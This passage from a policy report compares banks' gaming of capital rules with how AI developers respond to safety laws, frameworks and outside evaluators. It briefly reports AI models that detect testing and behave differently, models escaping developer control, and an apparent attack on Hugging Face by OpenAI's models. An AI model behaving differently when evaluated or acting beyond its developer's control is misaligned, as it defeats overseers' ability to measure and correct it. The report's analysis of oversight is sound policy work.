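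For every 1,000 loans under the new approach, the banks' estimates implied about 18 defaults a year, but between 21 and 30 occurred, depending on the year. For every 1,000 loans still waiting for approval, the estimates implied 26 defaults, and between 19 and 26 occurred.

The two sets of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. One bank's estimate counted towards its capital requirement and the other's did not. The estimates that counted were 22% to 29% lower, even though both banks were predicting the same event and supervisors had approved the banks' better models first. Those models were slightly better at ranking borrowers from safe to risky, but they understated how many would default.

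The gap was widest among the borrowers that banks reported as safest. The table divides the loans into four groups of equal number.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults relative to reported | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, as reported | Capital if banks had used actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
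| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so slightly lowering their estimated default rates reduces required capital the most. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if they had used actual default rates. The first group accounts for about €24 billion of that.

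The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans with low risk estimates were riskier than estimated. They charged 8.8% on average for these loans and 7.9% for the others, and the difference persisted between loans to the same company in the same year. This evidence is thinner than the rest because the records do not contain interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. Higher interest could make up for missing capital if the banks kept the extra income, but they paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders in those years.

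The banks could not simply adjust an approved model to give lower default estimates, and the estimates for existing customers did not fall when their loans moved to the new approach. Much of the understatement came from new loans. Estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans granted the year before. Some of a model's inputs are matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's management, and a bank can leave out a bad impression without breaking any rule. The American loan officers in the previous section, who earned bonuses for loan volume, seem to have done the same thing for a different reward.

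Other explanations are possible. If several banks compete for a customer, the one with the most optimistic model will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan. Many of the recorded estimates would then be too low, even though nobody intended it. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but a bank that believed its estimates would have had no reason to charge more interest. They also considered whether supervisors had caused the errors by making banks stick to approved models. If so, banks with more freedom should have made more accurate estimates. But under the advanced version of the rules, which gave banks more freedom, reported risk weights were lower and losses were higher.

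Banks short of capital gave the same company a lower risk estimate than well-capitalised banks did. This understatement disappeared among banks with capital ratios above 16.7%. The reform also helped the largest banks grow, since they could spread the cost of the models over more loans. They increased lending by about 9% relative to banks on fixed risk weights.

### Different answers about the same loan

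American banks often share a large loan in a syndicate, and each member reports to regulators its own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos used such reports from 15 banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk than the other members of the same syndicate. The estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

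Temperament alone seems unlikely to explain why banks with less capital made more optimistic estimates. The link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, whereas a bank that was optimistic by temperament would presumably set its prices by its estimates.

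This comparison shows which bank reported less risk than the others, but not whose estimate was right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their models did not yet determine their capital requirements, so they may have been responding to rules they expected to face.

Much of the disagreement between banks is probably honest. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their risk estimates for the same loans differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) found that lenders disagreed more about larger loans and in larger syndicates. A regulator needs to see a pattern over many loans to tell a careful bank with good information from one that needs to save capital, because a single low estimate could come from either.

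### Trading losses beyond the forecast

Banks report a value at risk for their trading, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators can check this figure quickly by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. A riskier bank should report a higher value at risk than a cautious one but have no more exceptions.

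Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to what it should be, but the number changed a lot.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

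A fall in a bank's capital of one standard deviation was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The estimate controls for each bank's usual accuracy and for market shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. It does not rule out that some banks' models got worse just when those banks lost money.

To deal with this, Begley and colleagues used the penalties for bad forecasts. Banks with up to four exceptions in a year are in the green zone, those with five to nine are in the yellow zone, and those with ten or more are in the red zone. Entering the yellow zone brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, so a bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth. A bank with five has already incurred much of that penalty. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. It seems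 unlikely that the quality of banks' models drops sharply at exactly five exceptions. Sizova also reports evidence of understated trading risk, using a larger dataset.

Part of the problem may be that the penalty is too small. Regulators set the capital requirement at three times the reported figure, rising to four times in the red zone. Suppose a bank's true figure is €10 million. If it reports that, it needs €30 million of capital. If it reports €7 million, it needs €21 million at first, and at most €28 million if the multiplier rises. Under the formula alone, a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter always needs less capital than if it had reported the true figure, although a supervisor can also order it to improve its model or stop using it.

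The delay also helps the bank, which saves capital while it is scarce and faces the penalty months later, when raising money may be easier. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed the reports to be reliable.

### Loans in a different legal form

Before the 2008 crisis, many banks avoided capital requirements by moving assets into conduits, separate companies they set up to buy loans and securities. Conduits usually held assets lasting three to five years and paid for them by issuing commercial paper, a form of debt they had to renew about every 30 days.

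The rules let banks hold less capital against loans they moved to a separate company, called a conduit, because this was supposed to pass the risk to the conduit's investors. But Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that banks had promised to repay most of the conduits' short-term debt if investors stopped renewing it. Most of these promises were "liquidity guarantees", which did not apply once the conduit's assets were in default. The contracts defined default by slow-moving measures such as the share of late payments, so in practice the debt always fell due before the assets counted as in default, and the bank had to pay.

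Banks had to hold at most a tenth as much capital against a liquidity guarantee as against the same assets on their own books. For $100 million of loans with a risk weight of 100%, that meant at most $0.8 million instead of $8 million.

The growth of conduits closely tracked changes in the capital rules. It stalled in 2001, when American regulators considered raising the capital requirement for guarantees, and resumed after they confirmed the lenient treatment in 2004. Conduits' outstanding commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Spain and Portugal did not allow the lower requirement, and banks there sponsored no conduits.

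Investors became alarmed in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities. By December, the value of outstanding paper had fallen to $833 billion. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full, and only 2.5% of the July total defaulted. The banks therefore bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

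Banks with little equity relative to their total assets used these guarantees most. Official ratios of capital to risk-weighted assets were a much weaker sign of heavy use, because the conduits had kept those ratios steady while the banks' real capacity to absorb losses shrank.

### Meeting a higher ratio by lending less

In 2011 the European Banking Authority told some of the largest banks in each country to reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. A bank with €8 million of capital and €100 million of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%. It can get to 9% by raising €1 million from shareholders or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about €89 million.

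The authority chose enough banks to cover half of each country's banking sector, so a bank that had to comply in one country was sometimes no bigger than a bank that was exempt in another. In *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, Mosk (2018) reports that he and three other economists compared such banks and found that those that had to comply raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the others. Both groups increased their capital by 19%, so the difference came entirely from lower risk-weighted assets.

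This was partly a real reduction in risk, since the banks cut their lending to companies and households. The cuts slowed growth at companies that relied heavily on these banks. Their investment grew 6 percentage points less than that of similar companies, and their sales grew 5 points less. The effect came from unlisted companies, which find it harder to borrow elsewhere.

Even the growth in capital was partly a result of how banks calculated it. A bank calculates its regulatory capital by taking the equity in its accounts and making certain deductions. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that banks in the exercise had reduced these deductions and so reported more capital without a matching increase in equity. They also examined whether lenient national authorities made this easier.

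Mosk suggests that regulators should demand an amount of new capital instead of a ratio. A bank can raise its ratio by lending less, but it can't raise a set amount of capital that way. The United States demanded set amounts in 2009, when it tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion.

### Smaller for a day

Many requirements depend on a bank's size on the last day of a quarter or year. Banks can reduce their repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds, for a few days at little cost. Repos at 23 large euro-area banks fell at year-ends, sometimes by more than 20% of the third-quarter amount, according to a European Central Bank blog post.

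Customers may also want fewer repos at the end of the year, so the dip alone does not prove that banks are managing their figures. Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2024), in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, used records of individual transactions to separate the two explanations. They traced the dip to banks' own demand and found that banks with less capital relative to total assets cut their repos more.

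Banks also have an incentive to reduce their derivatives at year-end. Regulators require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and they score each bank partly on its year-end volume of derivatives. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives traded directly between parties to this rule. That amounts to 3% to 5% of global activity.

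Reporting averages removes most of the benefit of cutting repos just before a reporting date. A bank that holds €50 billion of repos for 360 days of the year and €35 billion for the last five reports €35 billion on a year-end snapshot but €49.8 billion as a daily average. The trade publication Finadium notes that repo swings are smaller in Britain and the United States, where banks report averages, than in the euro area and Switzerland, where they used quarter-end figures.

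### What supervisors and capital achieved

Although banks game the rules, closer supervision also appears to make them safer. This is hard to prove because supervisors pay most attention to banks that already look risky. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) gets round this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 regional districts. Each district concentrates on its largest banks, so a bank in the top five of its district can receive more attention than a bank of the same size elsewhere.

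The top five banks in a Federal Reserve district receive 15% to 50% more hours of supervision than similar banks, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Federal Reserve's blog. Hirtle and colleagues found that these banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and that their performance fell less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. All three economists worked for the Federal Reserve, and a district's top banks may differ from others in ways the matching missed, but the finding suggests that closer supervision can reduce risk without a new capital formula.

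Warnings achieve less when supervisors don't enforce them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. It had bought long-term government-backed bonds, which carried low or zero risk weights and lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had been too slow to make the bank fix them.

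Higher capital has brought benefits too. Òscar Jordà and three other economists studied 17 countries since 1870 and found that those with better-capitalised banks did not have fewer crises but recovered from them faster. Large banks also entered the 2020 pandemic with far more capital than in 2007 and kept lending, although governments supported many of their borrowers. Higher requirements also reduce some lending. Behn and colleagues cite a British study in which raising a bank's requirement by one percentage point reduced its loan growth by about 7 points.

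### Leverage ratios, output floors and stress tests

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee still let banks use their own risk models but added limits. The leverage ratio, which has an international minimum of 3%, compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores risk weights. The output floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, which limits how much the bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models.

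The table applies both limits to the €100 million portfolio from the start of this section. It assumes that the bank has no other assets, the standard weight is 100%, and the same kinds of capital count for every rule.

| Weight from the bank's model | Model alone | With a 3% leverage ratio | With an output floor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €4.0 million | €4.0 million | €5.8 million |
| 40% | €3.2 million | €3.2 million | €5.8 million |
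| 30% | €2.4 million | €3.0 million | €5.8 million |

The leverage ratio matters only when the risk weight from a bank's model falls below 37.5%, so it limits only extreme underestimates of risk. Once the output floor applies, a lower risk estimate no longer reduces the capital a bank must hold, even if its loans really are safe. The European Union is phasing in the floor between 2025 and 2030. American regulators proposed new capital rules in March 2026, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog.

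In a stress test, the regulator imagines a severe recession, estimates each bank's losses in it, and checks whether enough capital would remain. The Federal Reserve uses its own models for this, so an American bank can't improve its result by adjusting its own estimates. It can still try to predict the test and avoid holdings that would lose heavily in the scenario. Banks complain that keeping the models secret is unfair. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish them, which would make the test easier to challenge and to prepare for.

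### The case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then a director at the Bank of England, argued in a 2012 speech that regulators should rely much more on simple measures, just as a dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of flight. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II was 347 and Basel III was 616. Haldane and his co-author Vasileios Madouros looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006 and found that the plain leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating banks that later failed from those that survived.

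The German evidence supports part of this argument. Many banks had over 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisors who approved them still missed a large understatement of risk. Behn and colleagues cite work by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who showed that a cruder rule can be better than a precise one if it is easier to enforce.

Critics reply that a leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company. A bank that must hold €3 million either way will prefer whichever pays more interest. This fault led regulators to replace Basel I. Simple rules also encourage arbitrage, and Bassi and colleagues name the leverage ratio as one of the main reasons for window dressing in repos.

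The evidence from 2006 is also problematic because most European banks did not have to meet a leverage ratio then, so they had little reason to manipulate it. The ratio may have predicted failure well partly because nobody was rewarding or penalising banks for it. Using both measures seems more sensible than choosing one, because a trick that improves the risk-weighted ratio often does not improve the leverage ratio.

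### How far the bank evidence applies to AI developers

Bank regulators can check forecasts against loss records. Behn and colleagues had nearly 238,000 observations of loans whose risk estimates counted towards capital requirements, and could compare those estimates with whether the borrower defaulted within a year. AI developers could have similar records for common faults. A developer might state before a release that attackers will get past a filter in 1% of attempts, and a regulator could count how many do. No such record exists for AI disasters, and banks are little better off with theirs. From 2002 to 2006 banks' trading losses exceeded forecasts much less often than the models predicted, so a supervisor reading that record in 2006 would have concluded that the models were too cautious.

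Banks also measure risk in a common unit, the probability of default, so economists could compare what different banks reported about the same loan. An AI model's chances of helping someone make a weapon and of deleting a customer's files don't combine into one number, and each developer describes dangerous capabilities in its own terms. Regulators could still make similar comparisons by having several evaluators answer the same narrow question about the same model without seeing one another's results.

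Teams of examiners monitor the largest American banks all year and can demand documents. Outside evaluators have mostly visited AI developers for a few weeks at a time, with the company's permission. The evidence that more hours of supervision reduce risk is about examiners with legal powers and long experience of one bank, so a short voluntary visit may have a smaller effect.

Capital is the hardest of these to replace, because it absorbs losses from any cause, even one no examiner foresaw. A regulator who suspects that every bank understates its risk can require them all to hold more. An AI developer could hold money to compensate some victims of an accident, and the prospect of paying would give its owners a reason to be careful, but the money could not undo deaths. The closest substitute is a margin of safety before release. For example, a developer could install the safeguards meant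 for a more dangerous model than its tests indicate.

Banks understated risk because their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, and they had some discretion over those estimates. An AI developer that tests its own models is in the same position if a bad result means expensive safeguards or a delay. Poor loss records make the problem worse because understatement is harder to catch. Banks understated risk most when they were short of capital. This suggests watching developers that are short of money or behind their rivals, although nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for them.

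AI developers could also change the form or timing of their work. If a rule applies only to released models, a developer can keep using a dangerous one internally. If evaluators test once, on a date known in advance, the developer may prepare for that date, as a bank can adjust its balance sheet for the end of the year. Unannounced tests would make this harder, as daily averages do for banks. Ratios can also mislead. If a model causes 50 incidents in a million tasks, the developer can halve the incident rate by adding a million trivial tasks that cause no incidents.

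Unlike loans, some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness), so evaluators can get a wrong answer even from a developer that reports everything honestly.

Some of the evidence on bank pay applies to AI developers better than the rest. Paying for volume weakened judgement in the Indian experiment, and it could do the same at an AI developer because releases are as easy to count as loans. Strong incentives worked in that experiment, but they depended on knowing which loans had failed, and a risk evaluator's employer seldom has comparable information. Share-based pay is probably a worse guide for AI developers than for banks, because more of the harm from a serious accident could fall on outsiders.

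The bank studies are also poor guides to the size of any effect at AI developers, and better estimates will be hard to get. Economists could measure what happened in Germany because there were 1,603 banks and supervisors approved their risk models at different times. The 2026 AI Safety Index covered only nine companies. If a new rule applies to all of them on the same day, researchers will struggle to separate its effect from everything else that changes that year. If a regulator introduced the rule earlier for some companies or types of AI model, researchers could compare those with the rest.

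## How AI developers respond to rules and to their own commitments

The first AI laws took effect at different times. California's took effect in January 2026, the European Union could fine developers from August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. But each law covers nearly every large AI developer at once, which leaves few uncovered ones for comparison. The evidence so far therefore comes from the texts of the rules, a study that scored companies' promises, several public disputes, and the terms on which developers have given outsiders access.

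### What each kind of rule rewards

| The rule depends on | Example | What real compliance looks like | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Extra safeguards above a test score | Measuring honestly and adding the safeguards | Get a score just below the line |
| A document | California's published safety framework | A specific plan that the developer follows | A plan too vague to break |
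| A process | Yearly audits in Illinois | Thorough checks that change decisions | Complete each step with little effort |
| An outcome | A lawsuit over harm | Preventing the harm | Make the harm hard to detect or trace |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and apply their main duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The largest developers are far above these thresholds, so they gain nothing by adjusting to them.

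Developers have more to gain from the thresholds they write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks. All twelve included accountability measures and a procedure for updates, but only eight included conditions for halting development, and only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. These last two elements were the rarest, and they are also among the most expensive to honour.

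xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear threshold, which barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, alleges that xAI released a programming model with a score of 71.9% a week later. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score by about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is hardly different from 51%. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies.

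California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, so specific promises add much more legal risk than vague ones.

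Gallagher argues that Anthropic responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had supported the bill, and any company's lawyers would also advise cautious drafting. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball's view that a law without detailed standards suits a fast-changing technology.

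The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025, which Meta declined to sign, offers one way to show compliance. Among other things, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The code's safety chapter also calls for signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessments, anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns, and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy. The item on incentives is the closest any of these rules comes to covering staff pay. But these signs are only examples, so a developer could run the survey, send the reminder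 and leave bonuses and equity awards as they are.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also mostly about process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the full text fits on one page.

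Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary process for the federal government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. The details were confidential, and in September advocates asked the president to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is.

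On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, claims that depend on the danger OpenAI created and what it told the public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the case yet.

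### Fines and revenue

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The table compares the largest fines with a company's annual revenue of $65 billion. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that figure.

| Rule | Largest fine | Time to earn it |
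|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 24 minutes for $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |
| White House Accord | None | None |

Suppose this company could follow its framework only by delaying a model for a week, at a cost of 1% of that week's revenue, or $12.5 million. A fine of $1 million would not make the delay worthwhile, even if the company were certain to receive it. The European fine could reach $1.95 billion, so a 0.64% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to justify the delay.

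A company might commit several violations at once, and it could lose customers or staff if it is found to have broken the law. But SB 53's fines are so small that the risk of losing customers or staff probably provides most of the deterrence. In its suit against OpenAI, California is demanding the profits from an entire line of business, which could be worth far more than the fines.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

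In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

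The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since publishing the details could help thieves. Others barely developed their own models, so the commitment was less relevant to them. Companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, so a low score, like a low grade in the AI Safety Index, may reflect a lack of disclosure.

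A high score also does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. OpenAI was already testing its models for dangers before it signed, and Wang and colleagues did not know what each company would have done without the commitments. They recommend that signatories of future commitments publish a report after six months on what they did and what they changed. The White House had created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. The Accord of 2026 adds outside evaluators but leaves the companies to work out the standards among themselves.

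### Disputes over OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as its own policy.

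Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied the claim. The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and expert judgement. Critics, including a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear.

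The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the allegation remains unproven. The dispute does show a weakness in the design, which is that nobody is responsible for deciding what a safety framework means before a release, so the developer's own interpretation applies at launch. In insurance, by contrast, courts usually interpret unclear policy terms against the insurer that wrote them.

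After the attack on Hugging Face in July, several critics believed that the models involved had reached "Critical" risk, a higher threshold in the same framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI had promised to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Even the head of the Midas Project saw room for doubt, because the threshold covers previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough.

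OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It promised a technical report, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. So the threshold eventually had an effect, but outsiders can't establish whether OpenAI should have applied it to the earlier models.

Google faced a smaller dispute in February 2026 over Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. An update raised the mode's score on a reasoning benchmark to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk tests after a material increase in performance. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model and that the tests of that model still applied. It later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model before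 Google announced it. If that inference is right, Google avoided its own requirement for new tests by describing a new model as an old one, much as banks avoided rules by relabelling loans.

### When developers rewrite their own rules

A developer can also change a commitment before having to keep it. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability and the company could not put the required safeguards in place. In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to do this unilaterally and said it would instead publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

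Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason, citing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. But he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

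Karnofsky's reason is worth taking seriously because banks under similar pressure underestimated the risk of their loans. Developers may measure more honestly under a softer rule, but such a rule also removes the measurements' main purpose. The people who explained the change also worked for the company that gained from it. Two critics had predicted in 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

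OpenAI had built some of this flexibility into its April 2025 framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

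The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve less when criminals can use another company's model. This holds for misuse, but less well for a model that escapes its developer's control, since a second such model adds a second danger. The clause could also lower standards step by step. Suppose three developers each have ten safeguards, and the least careful drops to four. A company that promises only to stay ahead of the worst could then drop to five. The requirements to announce and justify a change are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

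Revising a framework can be reasonable, because developers learn more about risks as they build new models. SB 53 allows changes to a framework if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines terms quoted by thezvi with those in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

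| Assessor | Agreed work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | OpenAI chooses which staff they talk to and can withhold some information |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, and is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
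| Goodfire | Analyses the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much less than an employee can see. METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. An employee can also follow an unexpected lead by messaging a colleague in another team. According to thezvi, the assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and none of the four is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor who works from an approved list of people and files is unlikely to find a problem that OpenAI left off the list.

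The agreements still contain useful protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

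The time available is also a large improvement. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

OpenAI described the November agreements as a first phase. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company links them to its promises under the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent evaluator and does not mention employees' access. The arrangement probably satisfies the Accord but not yet Altman's pledge. He set no public deadline, so the follow-up assessments planned for 2027 will show whether access grows.

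### Whistleblowers

Employees have access that outside evaluators lack, and laws can make it safer for them to report what they see. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Developers must notify these employees of their rights in writing every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has also created confidential reporting channels and protection for employees.

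The easiest way for developers to comply is to post the notice and collect signatures, but this does not ensure that staff feel safe reporting concerns. SB 53's protection also has gaps. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators removed contractors from it, although developers use contractors for much of their testing. The law also omits outside evaluators from the list of people to whom staff can safely report. It might therefore not have helped the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October 2026 after disputed contacts with outside safety organisations, even if their account is correct.

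### Changing the law instead

Developers and their allies also try to influence what the rules will require. The Assembly's analysis lists several ways SB 53 became weaker before it passed. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers now give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm, so a model that escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone may not count as a loss-of-control incident.

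An earlier draft of the law would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a separate analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't require them. The state's Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations opposed the draft unless legislators amended it. The record doesn't show which change came from which lobbyist, and legislators may have agreed with some of the objections.

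New York's law changed in the same direction. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The governor negotiated amendments that cut the fines and removed the ban, in effect replacing a rule about outcomes with one about documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three states now share a basic template.

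The larger contest is over preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws. Companies reasonably prefer one set of rules to 50, but a weak federal law would also free them from stronger state ones. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described the industry's push for preemption, backed by new political funds, including one from Meta. The article expressed doubt that such funds swing elections, and noted that an attempt to suspend state AI laws had failed to win even 50 votes in the Senate.

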